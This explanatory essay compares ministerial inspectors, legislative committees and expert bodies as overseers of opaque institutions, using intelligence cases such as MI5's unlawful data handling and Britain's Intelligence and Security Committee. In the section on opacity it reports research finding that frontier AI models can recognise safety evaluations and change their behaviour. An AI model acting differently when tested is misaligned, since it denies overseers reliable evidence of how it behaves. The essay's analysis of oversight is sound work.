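# Choosing an overseer for a technically opaque institution: ministers, legislators or expert committees

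## What makes an institution hard to check, and who does the checking

A review body, or overseer, is an organisation outside an institution's chain of command that examines and reports on what the institution does. Many public institutions need little of this because ordinary people can see how they are doing, as parents can with a school and patients with a hospital. A technically opaque institution is one whose conduct outsiders cannot judge without access to hidden records, specialist skill, or both. Intelligence agencies are the longest-studied case, and the newest is frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

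Until the mid-1970s, nearly all democracies left oversight of intelligence to ministers, as Born and Leigh recount in *Democratic Accountability of Intelligence Services*, a comparison of eleven states. Until 1989, the only official account of what Britain's security services did was a directive that a home secretary had issued in 1952. Scandal usually prompted reform. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) describes how American investigators in 1975 uncovered illegal wiretaps and mail openings, assassination plots, and FBI smear campaigns against opponents of the Vietnam War and critics of the slow pace of civil rights. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee the next year, and the House of Representatives followed in 1977.

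Born and Leigh argue that secret agencies need stricter control than schools or welfare offices, because the secrecy that protects their operations can also hide illegality, waste and corruption. They add that ministers, who have to direct the agencies, need oversight too, because an organisation that can bug rooms and enter homes unseen is a temptation to any politician with domestic rivals.

Review is closely related to regulation, audit and adjudication. Regulation sets binding rules and penalises those who break them. Audit compares accounts or records with a fixed standard. Adjudication settles a dispute or an application with a binding ruling. A review body examines conduct more broadly and usually finishes with findings and recommendations, though these categories overlap. For example, Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman can order an agency to stop surveillance that the ombudsman considers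 unlawful, as the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) notes in *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023).

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell divided the opacity of machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from data, into three types. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises them as intentional concealment by the developer, technical illiteracy in the user, and a mismatch between the system's mathematics and the way people reason. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a similar division by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman into secrecy, complexity and "natural" opacity. Both schemes apply to institutions with little change. An outsider may fail to understand an institution because it hides things, because the outsider lacks the skill to follow them, or because even the insiders do not fully understand its systems. Distinguishing these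 causes matters in practice because a remedy for one does nothing for another.

An access right, meaning a legal or contractual power to see records, systems, premises and staff, overcomes deliberate secrecy. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, with trade-secret protection as the only obstacle. When a defendant challenged the program, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify its method. The court let judges keep using it, with written warnings about its limits and a ban on letting it determine the sentence, though a disclosure order would have done more to address the secrecy.

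Overseers can also lack the technical skill to check an institution, even when they have full access to its data. For the 2017 volume of FRA's *Surveillance by intelligence services*, researchers interviewed overseers in seven EU countries. By then every member state gave at least one overseer full access to the relevant data, yet the overseers named missing technical expertise among their biggest challenges. All seven countries allowed them to employ technical experts or bring them in case by case, but they rarely brought experts in for individual cases. The remedy here is recruitment and money. A body that has the skill can still have too little of it for the volume of work. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning, and Rost observes that its reviewers can assess each one but struggle with the whole portfolio.

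Full access and excellent engineers are not enough for an overseer when the developer's own engineers do not understand the system. Engineers do not write a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, rule by rule. They run a training process that adjusts a vast number of internal values, called weights, until the outputs fit the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the puzzle of how the finished network gets from an input to an output from the puzzle of how training produced that network. The article connects the second puzzle with features familiar from complex natural systems, including sensitivity to small differences at the start.

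Rost also reports that frontier models can recognise a safety evaluation, with an accuracy approaching 80% in the work Rost cites, and adjust their behaviour to it. An evaluator who holds the weights and training logs may therefore be unable to tell what the model will do in ordinary use. Overseers can still use research, repeated testing under varied conditions, and powers that do not require understanding how the system works, such as ordering a shutdown. Rost offers the wider argument, that governance strains more as AI systems outgrow their overseers, as a hypothesis based on one author's ratings of six cases. The narrower point, that access to a model may not be enough to predict its behaviour, does not depend on those ratings.

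### Patrols and alarms

All oversight involves what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want different things. A householder who hires a builder faces this problem, as does a parliament that sets up a spy agency. Scholars have disagreed about how serious it is. According to *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), one camp assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegating a task means giving up control of it. Another camp points to the amount of oversight that legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough.

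A review body is meant to narrow the gap in knowledge between an agency and the public, but it is also somebody's agent, and a public that cannot see into the agency usually cannot see into the overseer's secure reading room either. A second limit is that disclosure may not lead to understanding. Rost points out that principal-agent accounts assume the principal could in principle understand the information once the agent shares it. That assumption is fair for a hidden file but poor for a neural network.

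*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two methods of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mostly on fire alarms, and they defended the practice because patrols take time and money, while people with a grievance will do much of the searching unpaid.

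This defence depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, and people under secret surveillance generally do not. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights observed that a person could lose the right to privacy without knowing it, and so without any chance of a remedy. In a later German case, *Weber and Saravia v. Germany*, the court added that people have little scope to go to court unless the authorities tell them about the surveillance afterwards, although it did not treat a failure to tell them as proof that the surveillance was unjustified.

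The outsiders who usually alert overseers to problems are missing too. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told Grossman and Simon (*And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, 2008) that intelligence is "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who follow the rest of the federal government. He contrasted it with Walter Reed, a military hospital whose problems newspaper reporters had exposed. That leaves leaks and whistleblowers. A leak in 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk (Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues, *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). Such warnings come late, and the people who give them may lose their careers.

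Johnson counted only four alarms between 1975 and 2003 that set off major inquiries into American intelligence: newspaper reports of domestic spying, a foreign newspaper's disclosure of the Iran-contra affair (secret arms sales to Iran that helped to fund rebels in Nicaragua), a failure in Somalia together with the discovery of a Russian mole in the CIA, and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The inquiries filled about three years. For the rest of the period, oversight consisted of patrolling by the few committee members who cared to do it. Grossman and Simon are more critical and call the committees largely reactive. Their view is closer to Johnson's than it seems, since he also thinks that most members put little effort into patrolling.

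Patrols have their own weakness, because the agency decides much of what they see. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate committee, wrote in 1992 that the committee was especially reliant on information from "the very Community we hope to oversee", in a passage that FAS republished in *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013). The political scientist Amy Zegart similarly complained in an interview with Henry Farrell that legislators know only what the executive chooses to tell them about intelligence. Mike DeWine, then a senator, said that officials answer questions if the questioner asks the right ones. The value of routinely inspecting a technically opaque institution therefore depends largely on the inspector's right of access and ability to think of the right questions.

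### Three families of overseer and five links

There are three main candidates for the job:

- An **executive review body** is one that ministers or a president appoint, or that reports chiefly to them.
- A **legislative committee** is a review body whose members are sitting legislators.
- A **cross-party expert committee** consists of people who are not sitting legislators and whom parliament chooses, or whom the government appoints with the agreement of several parties.

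Born and Leigh divide overseers slightly differently, into the executive, parliament and independent bodies, with courts and ombudsmen in the last group. Someone designing a review body will find it more useful to set courts aside, because they adjudicate, and to ask who chose the members of each "independent" body.

Most democracies combine different types of overseer. In 2023 FRA found specialised parliamentary committees in 22 of the 27 EU states. Cyprus, Poland and Sweden used a committee with wider duties, while Ireland and Malta had no parliamentary oversight of intelligence. FRA also listed expert overseers in 18 of the 27, several of which had more than one. Austria has two. The Legal Protection Commissioner sits at the interior ministry, and a 2021 reform added an Independent Control Commission. The National Council, the lower house of parliament, appoints the commission's five legally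 trained members by a two-thirds majority, and they work from premises separate from the intelligence agency's. FRA lists both as expert bodies, so the category doesn't separate overseers based in a ministry from those appointed by parliament.

The phrase "reports to" is just as vague, because it covers five separate relationships: who appoints the overseer, who funds it, who can dismiss its members, who receives its reports, and who decides whether to publish them. Each gives a different kind of influence. Whoever appoints the members can pick agreeable people. Whoever funds the office can leave it short of staff without changing its legal powers, and whoever can dismiss members can influence them without openly threatening to do so. Whoever receives the reports learns of trouble first and may be able to hide it, unless someone else controls publication.

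Different bodies may appoint an overseer, receive its reports, remove it and fund it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, supervises the use of covert surveillance powers. The Prime Minister appoints the commissioner and receives the annual report. According to IPCO's *Annual Reports* page, the Prime Minister then lays the report in Parliament. The commissioner may publish certain other reports if the Prime Minister asks. Removing a commissioner during a three-year term requires a vote of both Houses, except on a few grounds listed in the statute. The body is therefore expert in membership, but it reports to the executive, and Parliament largely controls removal. *Comparative International Oversight Arrangements* (Richardson and Gilmour, 2016) compares overseers in nine countries on ten points, with separate entries for membership, tenure, appointment and dismissal,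 and reporting. Unfortunately, the ten points do not include funding, which is the easiest link to overlook.

### Four questions an overseer may have to answer

People who disagree about whether an overseer is any good often have different jobs in mind. Zegart, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, remarks that what counts as good oversight depends on who is judging, and that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the oil company BP would disagree about how best to regulate offshore drilling. It helps to ask the narrower question of what the overseer is supposed to find out. According to FRA, European overseers variously examine legality, efficiency, policy and finances. For a technically opaque institution, the list reduces to four questions, and the fair test of a review body is which of them it can answer.

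| Question | Evidence it needs | Skill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Was it lawful? | The law, the authorisations, case files, logs of what staff and systems did | Legal training, and enough technical knowledge to tell whether the logs are complete |
| Did it work? | Results set against a stated aim, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Operational experience and statistics |
| Was it wise? | Costs and benefits of every kind, and the alternatives | Political judgement, and the standing to weigh one value against another |
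| Is it safe? | Test results, incident records, analysis of how the system and its safeguards could fail | Engineering and science, including the ability to design fresh tests |

A programme may be lawful but useless, or it may work but do more harm through lost trust than good. Documents are most useful for settling whether a programme is lawful, which helps explain why so many overseers are lawyers. It is harder to establish whether a programme worked. Grossman and Simon note that the greatest intelligence successes are attacks that never happened and that the public never hears about. The agency that claims such a success usually holds the only evidence for it.

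On the wisdom of intelligence collection, Rascoff (2016) argues for oversight that makes collection effective while limiting its harms, including damage to diplomacy, American companies and privacy. He thinks the President, with the staff of the National Security Council, is best placed to provide it. His argument is strong because few others see all those harms at once. But the President is also the main user of the agencies' intelligence, and Born and Leigh's warning about the temptations of office applies to anyone who both uses secret information and judges how it was obtained.

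Unlike the rest, safety is mainly about the future. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Rost notes that nothing comparable exists for AI, where an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. An overseer's report that a model passed every test therefore gives useful information about the tests but less about the model itself.

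## Review bodies that answer to ministers or a president

The case for an executive review body rests on ministers' accountability to parliament for the agencies under them. Born and Leigh argue that this accountability works only if ministers actually control an agency and know enough about what it does in their name. Where ministers do not, Born and Leigh consider a parliamentary committee a poor substitute, because legislators can review an agency's spending and use of powers afterwards but cannot direct it from day to day. On this view, a review body that keeps the minister informed also helps parliament.

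The main objection is that ministers may have ordered or approved the activity under review. In Britain a secretary of state signs the warrants for interception, so an inspector who finds the interception unlawful may also be finding the minister at fault. The minister therefore has a motive to narrow the inquiry or withhold the report. To create a paper trail, Australia, Canada and Hungary require ministers to put their instructions to the agencies in writing, and Australian law entitles the country's Inspector-General to a prompt copy. This helps when a minister gives an explicit order, but not when a minister quietly lets an activity continue.

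Ministers can order a correction at once, whereas most inspectors can only recommend one. This helps when the minister wants to act, but a minister who relies on intelligence from an unlawful programme may be slow to stop it.

Ministers also already have access to the secrets, so a review body that reports to them lets few more people in on them, and an agency has little excuse for refusing to talk to it. However, reviewers can't ask for a file they don't know exists, even if they are entitled to see it. Secrecy also limits what these bodies can offer the public. Born and Leigh observe that most inspectors general work inside a "ring of secrecy" and exist mainly to strengthen accountability to the executive.

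Finally, a minister who hears about an agency only from its director cannot tell whether the account is candid or self-serving. This is the most persuasive part of the case, since even a purely self-interested minister would rather learn of a scandal from an inspector than from a newspaper. But it depends on the inspector gathering information independently, because an inspector who reads only what the agency hands over will repeat the director's account.

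Paul Buchanan, a security consultant, rejects review bodies that answer to the executive in a primer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He calls overseers inside the executive "a fig leaf" if they depend on the agencies or the chief executive for resources. He prefers permanent bodies under the legislature and the judiciary, with their own funding and the power to question officials under oath, or a board that the executive nominates and the legislature ratifies by consensus.

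The best reply is that Buchanan's complaint is mostly about dependence, which a legislature can reduce by statute wherever in government the body sits. A body that tells a minister unwelcome truths is also useful, even if the public never hears them. It gives false reassurance when a government cites its existence as proof that all is well. But the reply works only if the law protects the body's money, staff and access, and in many places it does not.

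### How an American inspector general works

The modern inspector general is largely an American invention. The Intelligence Community Inspector General has the widest remit of any inspector general in intelligence, covering 18 intelligence elements and more than 40 smaller coordination offices. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the office sits within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, described its work to the House intelligence committee in his *Statement for the Record* of 24 June 2026.

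Congress mandates some of an inspector general's reviews, the inspector general chooses others, and employees and members of the public bring complaints to a hotline. Staff sort the complaints, refer some to other agencies, and open a preliminary review where the facts are unclear. If a case goes further, investigators request records and interview witnesses. The statute gives them direct access to information, people and premises, and an agency cannot refuse simply because the material is classified.

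American inspectors general must keep both the head of their department and Congress fully informed. Robert Storch, then the Defense Department's inspector general, described this dual duty as a challenge at a meeting of overseers from five allied countries, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *2023 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. Congress also directs a sizeable part of their work, so they answer less exclusively to the executive than their appointment suggests.

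Fox reported that in the six months before his testimony, the office handled 1,177 new hotline contacts and made 134 referrals. It completed 11 investigations and eight preliminary reviews, and issued five audit and inspection reports with 30 recommendations. Many calls to any hotline lead nowhere or belong elsewhere, so comparing the 1,177 contacts with the 11 investigations doesn't give a failure rate. But Fox did say that his staffing forces him to triage.

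Serious complaints that involve secret information, which the law calls "urgent concerns", follow a faster procedure. It gives people with security clearances a lawful alternative to leaking. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is urgent and appears credible. The office received 52 such complaints in five fiscal years, and Fox found systemic delays when he reviewed how it had handled them.

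A case from January 2026 shows how the fourteen-day deadline can defeat the purpose of a review. The complaint concerned an agency that had investigated ODNI staff, apparently without authority, after a leak. Fox asked several parts of the agency for their records, including its own inspector general. The inspector general's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. Fox had to rule on the fourteenth day without being confident that his team had the evidence. His office belongs to ODNI, so he was also examining a dispute involving his parent organisation.

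Other delays came from prosecutors and police. In February 2023 the office learned that an intelligence employee had bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company. It waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decide not to prosecute, and the employee kept their job and clearance in the meantime. In another case, a contractor had searched 159 people's security profiles without permission. Investigators waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before interviewing the contractor. Removing the contractor took another 15 months.

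Fox told these stories while asking Congress to pass a bill that would give him criminal investigators with law-enforcement authority, which he said 25 other inspectors general already have. He had good reason to pick his worst cases, and his talk of "agentic tribalism" among career officers is one side's view of a dispute. The dates and waiting times are more useful, because the committee can check them. They suggest two separate problems: the wait for prosecutors, and agencies' control over access to their own systems, staff and records, which Fox said prevents his office from looking "directly under the hood". Criminal investigators would probably shorten the wait, but they would do less about access.

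### Australia's version

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS) has a similar role but fewer obstacles. By law, it helps ministers oversee the intelligence agencies by checking whether the agencies act lawfully, properly and consistently with human rights. According to IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026), its staff can enter agency premises and retrieve information directly from agency systems. In a formal inquiry, the Inspector-General can compel people to answer questions, produce documents and give sworn evidence, much as a royal commission can. By contrast, Fox's investigators could not compel testimony from a former senior official suspected of improperly influencing contracts, and did not interview that person until more than three years after opening the case.

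The Inspector-General can start an inquiry without anyone's permission. The prime minister, the attorney-general and the responsible minister can also ask for one, and the 2026 plan lets parliament's intelligence committee do the same. Ministers and parliament receive classified information, and the public gets an annual report. Before the report is published, each agency confirms that the passages about it will not harm security, which gives the agencies some influence over what the public reads.

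In the year to June 2025, the office completed 74 inspections and received 64 complaints, while the agencies themselves reported 42 compliance incidents, according to IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025). The Inspector-General judged that the breaches of law or propriety were towards the less serious end and that agencies readily corrected them. An outsider cannot tell from the report whether the agencies were behaving well or the inspectors missed something. The mix of inspections and self-reports is at least reassuring, because it shows that the office is not relying only on the agencies to report their own breaches.

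Capacity is a bigger worry. The office had 49 permanent employees in June 2025 and could not fill all its posts, partly because security clearances take so long. In June 2026 its remit grew from six agencies to ten.

### What MI5 told the commissioner, and when

Unlike Fox and the Australian Inspector-General, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads the judges who must approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant. The commissioner also has inspectors and a Technology Advisory Panel. Even so, the commissioner's office did not know for years that MI5, the domestic security service, was breaking the law in one of its "technology environments", a computer system where it stored and analysed data gathered under warrant. The law required MI5 to limit the copying of such data and to delete it once there were no longer grounds to keep it.

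Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Its judgment in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023) quotes enough internal papers for readers to compare what MI5 knew with what it told its overseers.

| Date | Inside MI5 | What overseers heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A minute of 18 November records that MI5 keeps "a vast amount of data" it does not need | An earlier commissioner inspects on 26 November and finds a good level of compliance |
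| 2016 | Staff find that data may be sitting in "ungoverned spaces"; from May, MI5 knows of a very high risk that it is breaking the law | The commissioner hears nothing; in December the Home Office learns of a "red" compliance risk, without details |
| October 2018 | Board members learn that the systems are not handling data lawfully | MI5 tells the Home Office that it no longer needs to brief the commissioner |
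| January 2019 | A board committee decides on 24 January to inform the commissioner | On 31 January MI5's deputy head writes to the commissioner that implementing the new surveillance law "has gone well so far" |
| February 2019 | | MI5 briefs the commissioner on 27 February |

On the day of that letter, the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, published his first annual report. In an accompanying statement (IPCO, 2019), he said that his inspectors had continued to successfully challenge how public bodies used their powers. An earlier commissioner had already looked into the subject in 2013, when he asked the agencies about every general database of intercepted material. He found that MI5 kept some of the material too long and deleted some of it inadequately, but he accepted that it would be impractical to demand major changes while MI5 was reforming its computer systems.

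Once Fulford knew, he asked for a written account, received it on 11 March and sent inspectors in a week later, with help from the technology panel. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* recounts that they read MI5's internal documents and concluded that MI5 had clearly understood some of the risks by January 2018 at the latest. On 5 April he ruled that MI5 had held and handled the data unlawfully, and warned that the judges would probably reject future warrant applications for data held in that system unless MI5 kept satisfying him that it was complying. His office spent 48 days at MI5 that year. By October he had judged MI5's use of the system fit for purpose, according to IPCO's *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019).

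The tribunal found serious failings from late 2014 onwards and held that MI5 should have dealt with them urgently. MI5 accepted that it should have told the commissioner in 2016. The tribunal had no evidence that officers tried to hide anything, and called the failure to disclose "a serious misjudgement". It declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, reasoning that doing so would badly damage national security, that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long, and that there was no evidence of harm to any individual.

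The case also reflected badly on ministers. From December 2016 the Home Office received repeated warnings of a red risk that MI5 was not complying with the law. The official overseeing MI5 took this to mean that MI5 might break the law in future, and did not ask which legal duties were at stake. The tribunal held that the failure to inquire was irrational and that warrants issued between late 2014 and April 2019 were unlawful. The minister was supposed to have a second source of information, but had the same source as the commissioner and did not question it.

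The campaign groups argued that the whole system depended on MI5 reporting itself. The tribunal disagreed, citing Fulford's vigorous response as proof that the safeguards worked. That may settle whether the surveillance regime was legally adequate, but it is weaker evidence that the regime was adequate in practice. Fulford's response shows what a skilled commissioner can do after a disclosure, but gives little indication of whether he could have found the problem without one. A five-day inspection in March 2019 found evidence that had been in MI5's files for at least a year.

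MI5 told Fulford that it had not sufficiently understood the problem itself until late 2018. He did not accept this as an excuse, but MI5 did struggle to establish what data the system held. This makes oversight harder still, because even honest staff cannot fully report on systems that their institution does not understand.

### Signs that such a body is working

A quiet annual report proves little, since an overseer that finds nothing and one that misses everything can publish the same document. Some other things are easier to read:

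- **Who found the serious problems.** It is a bad sign if nearly all of them came from the institution's own reports or from the press. A healthy body can point to some that its inspectors found first.
- **How long the institution knew before the overseer did.** At MI5 the gap was almost three years, counting from May 2016. Overseers can measure this for every reported breach by asking for the earliest internal document that mentions it.
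- **Whether inspectors can fetch records themselves.** An office that has to send requests may get the answer Fox got. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes an arrangement in New Zealand that avoids this, with terminals in the inspector-general's own offices that connect directly to the agencies' systems.
- **Whether its findings ever reach the minister's own decisions.** In the MI5 case, the ruling that home secretaries had acted unlawfully came from the tribunal, after campaigners sued.
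- **What the minister does with a warning.** Written questions with dated answers are a good sign. Home Office officials did meet MI5 about the red risk in February 2017, but nobody took minutes, and the official who attended could later recall the discussion only in general terms.
- **Whether staff numbers keep up with the remit.** A government can add agencies to an inspector's list in a day, but recruiting and clearing the people to inspect them takes much longer.

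## Review committees made up of legislators

A legislative committee reports to a parliament, whereas inspectors who answer to ministers often have to report a problem to the people who caused it. Voters can remove the committee's members, who also vote on the budgets of the agencies they oversee and on the laws that govern those agencies. Opposition members have a motive to look for mistakes that the government's supporters would rather not find.

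Legislators can also make a government explain itself in public. An inspector general can demand records but cannot publicly question a prime minister. On Friday 27 November 2026, attackers struck the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The following Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the chairs of the House of Commons committees. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that the first question was about the attack. Burnham confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools.

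The power to change a law may matter more in the long run. In drafting what became Britain's National Security Act 2023, ministers wanted to exempt the intelligence services automatically from part of the criminal law on offences overseas. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the services, proposed a narrower legal defence, and both Houses accepted it, according to the committee's *Press Notice* of December 2025. Most members of either House could not have seen the secret work that the clause would protect, so they needed colleagues who had seen it.

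CNAS (2019), an American think tank, similarly describes the US intelligence committees as a proxy for the two chambers. The arrangement depends on how hard the committees work. Before the permanent committees existed, subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* says that Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves at the time.

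### Why members rarely become experts

Legislators are short of time, and overseeing intelligence takes a lot of it. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics took up half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. Members have to read classified papers in a secure room, and one staffer guessed that fewer than half ever came in to do so. Both remarks appear in Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, which draws on interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff and compares the intelligence committees with others in Congress.

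| Measure | Years | Intelligence committee | Other committees in the same chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings, House | 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight and Government Reform 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate | 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Members who served ten years or more, Senate | 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
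| Full-time staff, Senate | 1977 and 2007 | 40, then 34 | Armed Services up 59%; Banking roughly level |

Zegart also counted hearings by fifteen committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005, and the intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one. In the House, only 5% of intelligence committee members were long-serving, compared with 32% on Armed Services. Two of the 535 members of the Congress that sat in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked in an intelligence agency.

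The counts of hearings and bills are the weaker part of this evidence. Intelligence is a narrower subject than commerce, so its committee will see fewer bills. Zegart acknowledges that nobody can count staff phone calls, or the schemes that officials drop because they fear a hearing. The figures on experience are harder to dismiss, although they are now nearly twenty years old.

She attributes this to electoral incentives. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers vote, organise and supply free information, but intelligence has no comparable constituency. Members cannot tell constituents what they did on the committee, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called serving on it an act of patriotism because nobody gets a bridge or a road out of it. Prominent members increasingly went elsewhere, and the share of the Senate committee who also held top posts in the chamber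 fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007.

Congress's own term limits made matters worse. The House has limited members to four terms on its intelligence committee since 1977, and the Senate had term limits for nearly thirty years before it abolished them in 2005. Many people defend the limits as a guard against capture, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the institution it oversees. Zegart doubts this, because Congress sets no such limit for the armed services committees, which face the same danger. She thinks members like the limits because they make it easy to leave the committee.

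Specialist staff could make up for inexperienced members, but Congress has not used them that way. The Government Accountability Office audits most of the federal government for Congress. When Zegart wrote, it had not audited the CIA for more than forty years, at the insistence of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department. A 2010 bill let the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the agencies the office would audit, decide its role.

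The intelligence committees also have less control over spending than they appear to, because they authorise programmes but a separate appropriations committee provides the money. In the Senate, the subcommittee that handles intelligence funding also handles the whole defence budget, which came to $636 billion in 2010. Kit Bond, then the intelligence committee's vice chairman, said the subcommittee usually got through the entire intelligence bill in about twenty minutes. Agencies that lost an argument with the intelligence committee could take their case to these busier colleagues.

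The Senate intelligence committee voted twice, with bipartisan support, to cancel one satellite programme, but it survived. Its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and according to press reports it could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the 2001 attacks, recommended combining the power to authorise with the power to fund. The Senate rejected the idea by 73 votes to 24, and only one member of its appropriations committee voted in favour.

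Members may also be unable to use what they learn. John Rockefeller, then the committee's vice chairman, publicly objected to the satellite programme in 2004, but he could not describe it. A year earlier, officials had briefed him on a secret programme to intercept communications without warrants. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules stopped him consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, but he had no lawful way to alert the public at the time.

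Party loyalty is harder to measure. Leon Panetta, who spent sixteen years in Congress before he ran the CIA, said in 2009 that he had never seen Washington so partisan. Committee members who support the government may protect its leaders, while opponents may care more about embarrassing those leaders than about finding out what happened. Zegart thinks the electoral incentives matter more than which party is in charge, which would explain why weak oversight has continued through several changes of majority.

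### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the Houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. The committee oversees the spending, policies, administration and operations of MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and intelligence units in several departments. Canada has a similar committee of parliamentarians.

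The powers of the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee come from the Justice and Security Act 2013, and each has an exception. Agency heads must supply the information the committee asks for, unless a secretary of state vetoes the disclosure. It can generally examine only finished operations of significant national interest, unless the government asks it to look at a current one or volunteers the information. It writes its own reports, but the prime minister can remove material that would damage the agencies' work. These exceptions protect sources and live operations, but they also let ministers decide whether a request that might embarrass them would endanger security.

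These powers proved too limited for the committee's inquiry into Britain's part in the mistreatment and secret transfer of detainees after 2001. The committee wanted to question officers who had dealt with detainees or worked alongside the Americans who held them. The government refused to let most of them appear, and in 2018 the committee ended the inquiry because it could not produce a credible account without them. It published its findings from the documents, including 232 cases in which British officers kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. The documents established a pattern, but the committee could not ask the officers what they had understood or who had told them to continue.

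Elections also interrupt oversight by legislators, a problem that permanent inspectorates avoid. The committee dissolved on 30 May 2024 ahead of the general election, and Parliament did not reconstitute it until 16 December, leaving the agencies without a parliamentary committee to oversee them for 200 days. The committee published no annual report that year.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's most damaging dispute was about its office staff. They were based in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, which controlled their numbers and budget even though the committee oversees parts of it. In 2013 the government had agreed that the staff would move out, with safeguards until they did. The committee's *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee*, issued in May 2025 under the heading "Oversight crisis", describes those safeguards as "comprehensively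 dismantled".

The figures in the December notice show how far the Cabinet Office's control could go:

| | Approved staff (full-time equivalent) | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Set after the 2013 Act | 15.1 | £1.84 million |
| 2022/23 | | £1.635 million |
| 2024/25 | 9 | £1.425 million |

Over roughly the same period, annual spending by the bodies that the committee oversees rose by £3 billion. Recruitment was also difficult, and the committee's staffing fell to its lowest level in more than twenty years. The committee asked for 15 temporary staff on top of the original 15.1. The deputy prime minister agreed shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not carry out the decision. By May 2025 the committee was warning that it could not "keep its doors open" without more money.

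The committee has an interest in portraying itself as short of resources, and its notices give only its side. But the Cabinet Office has since conceded much of the point about resources. The committee used to meet the prime minister every year, but had not done so since 2014. On 14 July 2025 it met Keir Starmer, who promised to explore all options for making it independent. By December the committee had confirmation of the temporary posts and had begun recruiting, though its notice welcoming these developments still gave a Cabinet Office email address for its press officer.

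Ministers have been less willing to change the committee's powers. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government would let it summon witnesses and punish intelligence staff who misled it. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, Jarvis (2026) answered for the Cabinet Office on 1 April that the existing arrangements "remain fit for purpose". Two weeks later Jarvis confirmed the increase in budget and staff, and said that officials were still working with the committee on its "best operating model". The increase does not settle the committee's dependence on the department, which could withhold the next one. In *Cabinet Office*, Lewis (2026), a former chairman, described the department's role in the committee's affairs as dominant.

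A memorandum agreed with the prime minister lists the organisations the intelligence committee oversees, and in December 2025 the committee was still complaining that governments had failed to update it. When ministers set up new security teams in other departments, oversight of those teams is left to ordinary parliamentary committees, which are not equipped to scrutinise secret work fully. The intelligence committee maintains that its remit covers all such work across government, including work by organisations not on the list.

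The committee has nevertheless produced useful work. In its 2023 report on China, it found that the agencies had until recently recognised no responsibility for countering Chinese interference in Britain, and that the resources devoted to the threat were completely inadequate. An inspector checking warrants would have little reason to criticise policy and priorities in this way. But the committee's timing depends on others. It began an inquiry into the agencies' foreign partnerships in October 2019 and published the report in December 2023, after delays that it blamed on the agencies and the government.

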